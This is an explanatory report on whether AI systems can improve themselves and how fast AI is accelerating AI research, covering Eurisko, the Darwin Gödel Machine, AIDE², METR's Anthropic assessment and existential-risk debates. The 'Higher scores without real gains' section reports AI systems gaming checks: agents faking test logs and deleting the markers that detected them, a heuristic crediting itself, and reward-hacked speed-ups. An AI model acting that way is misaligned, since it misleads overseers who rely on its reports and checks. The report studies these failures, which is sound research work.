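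According to Patel, Erdil saw around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo saw a chance of more than 50%. Both men agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They were much further apart on dates. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

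## Has any AI system become better at improving itself?

A few experimental systems have become somewhat better at improving themselves, but nobody has shown that this can continue for long or speed up. Many more systems have rewritten parts of their own software and then done better at programming or research. Those results don't by themselves satisfy step 3 of the distinguishing claim, which requires each gain to raise the capacity for further gains.

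### A fair test

Suppose an AI agent (a language model plus software that lets it use tools) scores 20% on a programming exam, rewrites some of its own software, and then scores 30%. The new version is better at programming, but it may not be better at improving agents. To find out, you could give the old and new versions identical copies of a third agent and the same budget, and have each improve its copy. The new version passes this test if its copy then outperforms the other on tasks that neither version used while making improvements.

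The swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares two versions of an improver from the same starting point, because some systems are easier to improve than others. For example, two systems might both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver worked on the first and a later one on the second, the later one would look eight times as good, although they were equally skilled. Gains can also hide progress, because they shrink as a system gets close to a perfect score, even if its improver is getting better.

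*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the new improver must make its copy better as well as outperform the old improver. Otherwise, a new improver that made its copy worse could still qualify if the old one did more damage.

### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, could change how it made discoveries. It stored its rules of thumb, or heuristics, in the same form as the concepts it studied, so one heuristic could modify another. Each heuristic had a numerical rating of its worth, and the program relied more on those with high ratings. In 1981 Eurisko helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national tournament of the space game Traveller. Lenat sorted through the program's results every morning and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

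One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Eurisko soon stopped improving itself. Yudkowsky blamed its weakness as a designer, but without a swap test it is hard to tell whether Eurisko was weak at finding improvements or there were few easy ones to find.

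In 2003, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. It works on its ordinary tasks while searching for mathematical proofs about its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and its goal, and it may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search. But it makes a change only after proving that changing now has a higher expected payoff than continuing to search, which might turn up a better change.

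The Gödel machine is still a theoretical idea. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove in practice that the change will help. A new testing tool might help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how the model was trained and what it is working on. A better theorem prover would not solve this, because the proof would need an accurate theory of how the model behaves on tasks it has never seen. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems relaxed the requirement for proof and tested changes instead.

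### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, is the best-known of these systems. It begins with one coding agent, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Python code that gives the model two simple tools. In each of 80 rounds it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test attempts, suggests a new feature, and adds it to its own code. If the result can still edit code, it joins the archive. The agents can change their tools and working methods, but not the language model or the rules for picking agents from the archive.

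The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, even though Polyglot was not used in its development. This is good evidence that the changes did more than raise its score on one benchmark.

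The evidence that the agents became better improvers is weaker. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the system with a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, and found that this version's gains soon tapered off. Letting the improver change therefore seems to help over a whole run. But the agents being rewritten in the two runs soon differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether a later improver would do better than the original on the same agent.

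They also assumed that a better programmer would be better at improving itself, since rewriting its own code is a programming task. This is plausible, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between agents' scores on programming benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement, so the agent with the best score may not have the best descendants.

### AlphaEvolve

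Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, mostly improves things other than itself. People give it a program and an automatic way to score new versions. Gemini models suggest changes, and the system builds on those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

AlphaEvolve also found a 23% faster way to do one calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%. It therefore helped build later versions of the models it runs on. But people designed its search procedure, which stayed the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a system that changes only its outputs. The 1% saving doesn't show whether later Gemini models were better at finding improvements, so AlphaEvolve has no result on the improver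 test.

### Eight days of rewriting

In July 2026 the start-up Weco AI announced AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the second agent gets AI research tasks, such as training a model to make better predictions. It can see a public score while it works, but a rewrite of its code is kept only if it raises the average score on hidden data. Every version has the same budget in dollars, so none can score higher by spending more.

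Over eight days the first agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven were kept, and together they raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final version also matched or beat the commercial agent on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

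The run started from a simplified version of an earlier agent that people had designed, and Weco's commercial agent did the rewriting, so the result doesn't mean that eight days of AI work replaced two years of human work.

The agent doing the rewriting also stayed the same throughout, so the seven improvements don't show an agent getting better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an "ignition test". They started six new runs from the version that had emerged at step 47. That version did the rewriting in three runs, and the commercial agent did it in the other three. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The newer agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial one, but three runs each were too few to tell whether this was luck. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive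 and say that enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) quotes Weco as saying "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

### Higher scores without real gains

Like Eurisko's heuristic, a self-improving system can raise its score without getting any better, even by luck alone. Suppose a system tests 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that random error would lead it to keep about four, and that the recorded score would rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error. Two further runs of AIDE² kept two and four rewrites, so those counts alone would be weak evidence of progress. The main run's results on the four separate benchmarks are much more convincing.

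A system can also exploit mistakes in how people measure success. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics experiment in which changes passed their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn. The test for reaching a target accepted any position within a certain distance, and the system learned to stop exactly at the edge of that range. In another experiment, a language model trained on an AI judge's verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

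Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also describes cheating by its agents, which wrote fake logs of tests they had never run. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fake logs. Its honesty score rose only because the detector had stopped working.

An independent evaluator protects against this if the final test uses tasks that played no part in choosing the changes and its grader does not share the weaknesses of the grader used during the run. Using another company's model as the grader may not be enough, because in the experiment with the AI judge, judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

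Keeping the scores hidden may have helped AIDE² produce agents that cheat less. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on code for graphics chips, looking for speed-ups that appeared in an isolated test but disappeared when the code was used to train a real model. This kind of cheating fell from 55% of cases for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's commercial agent. Nobody had selected the agents for cheating less, and it's unclear which rewrites caused the drop.

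A fixed evaluator can hold a system back, however. The University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) reports that long searches stalled when the evaluation procedure stayed fixed. The system it describes, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore improves its evaluators too, and checks each new one against a fixed reference. But its own evaluator was one of the graders of its proof-writing agent. Chen and colleagues note that without that evaluator's marks, the agent no longer appeared to be ahead of a human-designed one, scoring 4.03 against 4.08.

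### Which systems have passed?

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of systems that improve themselves or other AI systems. Ninety described their systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of those 90 claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of the 26 ran a swap test with equal budgets. An AI assistant did much of the sorting for this review and made many mistakes, but an independent coder checked the studies that claimed a better improver. The table shows the four swap tests and the one for AIDE².

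| System | Improvers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP, a program that improves code, including its own | Original and self-improved | Better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI, which updates AI systems and its own methods for doing so | Original and updated | Updated improver added 7.2 points, original 4.9 |
| Sivia, which updates an agent's skills | Original and learned | Learned improver did better |
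| MASS, in which a model designs workflows for agents | First and second generation | Second generation did better |
| AIDE² | Commercial agent and newer agent | 0.782 and 0.780, inconclusive |

The MASS result is hard to trust because AI judges graded the gains, and one of the two outside judges had also written the practice tasks. Scores were flat on two benchmarks that ran the code to see if it worked. STOP suggests that self-improvement can depend on the underlying model, since the same method helped a strong model but not two weaker ones.

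MetaRSI is probably the clearest success. Liu and colleagues report that after five rounds, the updated improver had produced a total gain of 26.2 points, compared with 20.7 for the original. But the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers. The two had equal budgets, which excluded the cost of updating the improver. So the new improver was better, but we don't know whether spending that money on extra rounds with the old one would have helped more.

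Two reviews from the autumn of 2026 reach similar conclusions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and see the quality of feedback and the lack of independent checks as major obstacles. Liu and colleagues emphasise that stronger agents aren't necessarily better at making further improvements. Even if a few generations did get better at this, they argue, it would not show that progress will keep accelerating, because larger gains in one generation don't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

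### How much can small loops tell us?

These experiments clearly support step 2 of the distinguishing claim, that capable AI can do some of the work of designing AI. MetaRSI and STOP also give some support to a weak form of step 3, since they produced improvers that were better at making further improvements. An advantage that grew across many swap tests would be much stronger evidence.

These systems don't yet break the pattern described in step 4, because people still did essential work in all of them. People chose the tasks, built the tests and decided what would count as success. In the robotics experiment, they also had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every change the system kept. Researchers could hand over more of this work, but if an AI controls its own evaluation, it is harder to know whether its scores are meaningful.

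The small scale of the experiments also limits what we can conclude from their failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine, STOP and AIDE² changed the software around a language model, but not the model itself. Better tools can only get so much out of a fixed model, so progress in such a system might stall even if a company could keep improving AI by training new models. A swap test of that larger process would have two generations of AI each develop a successor from the same starting point, with the same chips. That would be extremely expensive, and a company competing with others would have little reason to give half of its chips to the older generation.

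## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and AI probably caused most of the increase. This is the best estimate for any leading company, although outsiders can check only part of the evidence. The researchers' own work has probably sped up by more than that, because waiting for experiments still slows overall progress. Estimates of their speedup range from about 2 to about 12 times.

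### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure covers only code that went into production, and gaps in the company's tracking probably make it slightly too low. But it measures who wrote the code, and engineers still directed and reviewed the work.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

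Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model as much as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results are useful for comparing models, but the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code left. By comparison, AlphaEvolve saved only 1% on the actual training of Gemini.

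In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model does much better when trained on correct answers than the weak model does on its own, and the aim was to close this gap without using those answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the 97% result is partly specific to this test.

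Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

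These were cases where the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the models were not better than researchers at choosing experiments, but they were improving at it, and it was one of the main things people still did.

Some of Anthropic's best examples come from ordinary engineering. Willison quotes its co-founder Tom Brown as saying that getting Claude running on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, and that Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no help. Brown was speaking in a video for potential investors, so he had good reason to pick an impressive case.

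### What is eight times as much code worth?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research Anthropic was getting from the extra code. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with that half. A Cobb-Douglas formula, like the one for labour and compute, then gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimated uplift is close to 3 whether or not coding can replace other research work. If it can't, researchers should have moved their time from coding to whatever was holding them up. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they would then have to code perhaps 23 times as fast, which would free up many hours for other work. If coding is a good substitute, they should have spent nearly all their time on it, and coding about 4 times as fast would be enough to produce that much code.

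Kwa found better reasons to lower the estimate. AI may help much more with unimportant code than with important code, which would reduce the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines to do the same thing, and correcting for this with a rough figure from an earlier experiment reduces the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a web-based task viewer that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but some colleagues thought this relied too heavily on a single measure.

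Even an uplift of 2.8 would not make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt which implies that such an uplift would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why the staff's own guess of 4 times is a strong claim. Taken literally, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered this very unlikely. Producing four times as much on a few suitable projects is much easier to believe.

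### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have changed so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it's still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

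METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that its data were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gained the most from AI, the trial would underestimate its benefits. Task times were also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. METR therefore had no reliable new figure to replace the slowdown found in its earlier trial, though the refusals suggest that developers found AI much more useful than before.

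In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. We would expect this gap if AI helps most with work that people would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work to 1.3 times what it would have been in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and tasks, but the contrast suggests that self-reports may still be too high.

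METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for using a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the sample size and question wording made the results weak evidence about risk.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal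 systems or unreleased models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

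The factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. That explanation no longer works well once internal models are included.

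AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress even if people invent it without AI's help.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

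Readers can't check that figure because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a list of methods that work would be valuable to a competitor. But the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the argument.

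Bot Mutiny also lists problems with the process. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk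 from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The assessment mainly covers well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. Scores on many of Anthropic's tests were also close to the maximum, which makes recent gains harder to measure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. But Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life", and METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

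### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates an uplift of about 10x. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts with effective compute. Suppose it used to double four times a year, twice from more computing power and twice from better algorithms. At twice the pace, it would double eight times a year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so computing power would still supply only two doublings. Algorithms would have to supply the other six, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of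 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

This step assumes that AECI scores rise in proportion to the number of doublings. The resulting figure falls between two in *AI 2027*, in which AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 4 in March 2027.

Cotra next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. A company would then need 4 to 9 times the labour to get 2 to 3 times the output without extra compute. Greenblatt's estimate gives labour a slightly larger role, which would lower the range to about 3.5 to 7.4 times. If labour and compute were strong complements, as in the earlier example where unlimited labour could at most double research, no amount of labour could triple it. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, chips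 are probably not yet such a tight constraint.

The last step accounts for the fact that improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's human workforce and compute used to grow fast enough to keep progress steady despite this. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, but the company doesn't hire any faster, so AI has to make up a difference that grows every month. Cotra therefore thinks the uplift must now be higher than the 4 to 9 needed at the start, and guesses about 10, though a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

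An uplift of 10 is equivalent to each researcher working ten days for every calendar day that passes. This differs from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would need managing and would duplicate some of each other's work.

The second step squares the result of the first, so small differences in the acceleration factor lead to very different uplifts. The table assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration, that algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress, and that labour and compute are equally important. It leaves out Cotra's last step.

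| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress, compared with before | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers leads to an uplift not far above Kwa's estimate, while its figure for Anthropic alone leads to one close to Cotra's. If AI caused only 80% of the increase to 1.9, the uplift needed would fall from 7.8 to about 6.

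Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff informally report for their newest internal models. This is some support for the calculation, but staff could be overestimating how much AI helps them, and the calculation could be too high as well. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the uplift of 4 its staff were then reporting. An uplift of 40 by October is hard to believe. If AI has doubled the pace, Anthropic probably underestimated how much making researchers faster speeds up overall progress.

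### OpenAI's research intern and its loss curve

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might completely fail. An intern usually works on a problem that someone else has chosen, so people would still direct the research if OpenAI reached the first goal.

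In early September 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its researchers were using coding agents. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers had begun to hand a lot of work to agents, but it doesn't show how much of that work an intern could have done or how useful the results were.

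*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released on 22 November, provides more direct evidence. It contains the company's record of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training better predictors as the main source of progress in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

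The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

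This is a much larger acceleration than METR found at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up OpenAI's research sevenfold. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all those improvements at once and use computing power it hadn't been able to use well before.

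The figures give this explanation some support. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the first fitted line falls in more than three and a half years. So the slow period probably includes a long stretch in which OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, and almost any recovery would look fast by comparison. AI might have helped with the recovery, but we can't determine how much from the curve.

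Loss also measures only the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models much more useful without changing their loss.

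### Are there more discoveries?

If AI is making researchers several times as productive, we might expect more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records in August. The discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply. Mathematical discovery had sped up somewhat, although new results in mathematics are harder to count. The pace of finding optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not changed dramatically.

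Optimisations are the closest of the three to AI research, so this is a reason for caution. But METR could count only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep their best ones secret. Anthropic tells investors that its methods for getting more out of the same chips are a competitive advantage. The note also came before many of AI's most important results in mathematics, so its finding on mathematics is out of date.

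More code can also fail to produce more progress because somebody has to check it. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench. Anthropic says that code review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. Claude now also checks every proposed change, and the company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on its website, so people would still have had to find the rest.

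### Is the acceleration sustaining itself?

AI progress has sped up, but nobody has shown that the acceleration can sustain itself. It would if each improvement in AI increased AI's boost to research enough to keep progress accelerating without faster growth in chips or staff.

If Anthropic stopped improving the AI its researchers use but let them keep an uplift of 10, research would go faster at first. But improvements would keep getting harder to find, and without a growing uplift to compensate, progress would gradually slow to its old pace. The company would need better and better AI to keep the faster pace, and to keep accelerating it would need the uplift to grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, which is the same balance that *r* measures.

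METR's factor of 1.9 doesn't show whether the pace is still rising, because it compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average pace before. A single jump to a faster but steady pace could produce the same number.

The uplift appears to have been growing. According to Kwa, in the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic's staff merged 2.5 times as much code per person as in the years before AI agents. That rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. This fits a weak form of step 3 of the distinguishing claim, because better AI helped people do more of the work that leads to better AI. But Kwa also says that compute was tripling every year, so better research alone did not produce the newer models. In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration without more chips or staff, though it was getting stronger.

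METR's assessment is still a reason to take self-sustaining acceleration more seriously. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so even people who study this closely had underestimated it. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the uplift to keep growing faster than the work gets harder, through several more generations of AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the details.

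## Does the case for existential risk depend on self-improvement?

The case for existential risk depends partly on self-improvement. AI could surpass people through ordinary progress, without doing any AI research, and some of the best-known warnings assume only that. But a sceptic can accept that AI will surpass people and still expect them to fix its faults as they find them, as they did with boilers and aircraft. Self-improvement is the main reason to think people might not have enough time to do this.

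### Who owes whom an argument?

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the 2008 debate at Econlib (2013) when it came out as a book. He agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan observed that clever adults don't usually get cleverer over time, even if they study intelligence for a living. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so he expected each gain in intelligence to be smaller than the last.

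Caplan thought he and Yudkowsky each had a fallback position. Yudkowsky's seemed to be "This time it's different", and Caplan's was "I'll believe it when I see it".

Some of Caplan's readers replied that people do make themselves smarter, for example by learning how to study or by working things out on paper. If so, people have been raising their own intelligence for centuries without an explosion, which supports Caplan. Others replied that people have no good way to alter their own brains, whereas a program could alter its own code. If they're right, we can't learn much about AI from human history. This second reply is stronger, because a company can at least use one model to help train a better one.

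Another reader asked whether Caplan would have waited to see the first atomic bomb or fled Hiroshima. Waiting to see works well enough with boilers, because one explosion kills a few people and engineers learn from it, but it is a bad rule when the first clear demonstration is the disaster. The example also sets a standard of evidence for people who give warnings, because by 1945 the physicists who expected the bomb to work had already run and measured a chain reaction in Chicago.

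In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson argued that anyone who wants a lot of effort to go into AI risk now needs a compelling reason not to wait, because people will understand the problem better later and resources spent today can't go to something else. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the same interview, adds that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

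Anyone who thinks AI has a one-in-four chance of killing everyone is predicting an event without precedent, and should be able to explain how it would happen. Sceptics should also defend their assumption that AI's failures will be small enough to survive and far enough apart to learn from. The record of past technologies supports that assumption only partly, because nobody would have survived an extinction to record it.

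### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, but gave his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He accepts that AI has real dangers, but calls most scenarios in which it kills everyone preposterous. His first example is an AI that maximises paperclips and uses our bodies as raw material.

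Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's first argument in full before replying. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals through people to a superintelligence that knows everything. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If he is right, these limits would also hold back a self-improving AI. It might become brilliant at programming without becoming good at politics, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

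Alexander's reply does not rely on self-improvement. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass us. He agrees that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to do so just below the human level. He cites studies that found a general factor of cognitive ability in rats, primates and birds as evidence against the idea that abilities are separate. He also notes that the AI systems that are best at translation tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting as well. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it.

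Alexander has the stronger argument about capability. People also have to observe and experiment, so having to do the same doesn't stop an AI from being better at science than they are. But the sceptic can accept this and still have a reasonable case. It took about six years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and people could use and study the models in between. If AI passes us at a similar pace, trial and error has a reasonable chance of working.

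Alexander and Pinker also agree more than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

### How self-improvement could break the pattern

Carmakers made cars safer by studying crashes and changing the cars. This works if the next model is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Suppose it takes four years to notice a fault in AI systems, agree on the cause and bring in a rule. If AI progress is twice as fast as it used to be, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the rule arrives after eight years' worth of change at the old pace, which makes regulation harder. At ten times the old pace, it arrives after forty years' worth, and most rules would be obsolete before they took effect. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup also requires AI to take over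 at least 90% of the work that sets the pace, so a self-improvement loop would have to be nearly complete as well as fast to outrun trial and error.

Tests can go out of date even sooner than rules. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people twelve hours. By then METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. This happened while people were still directing the research. But AI can also help write new tests and study new faults, so the risk depends on how much more it speeds up work on capability than work on safety.

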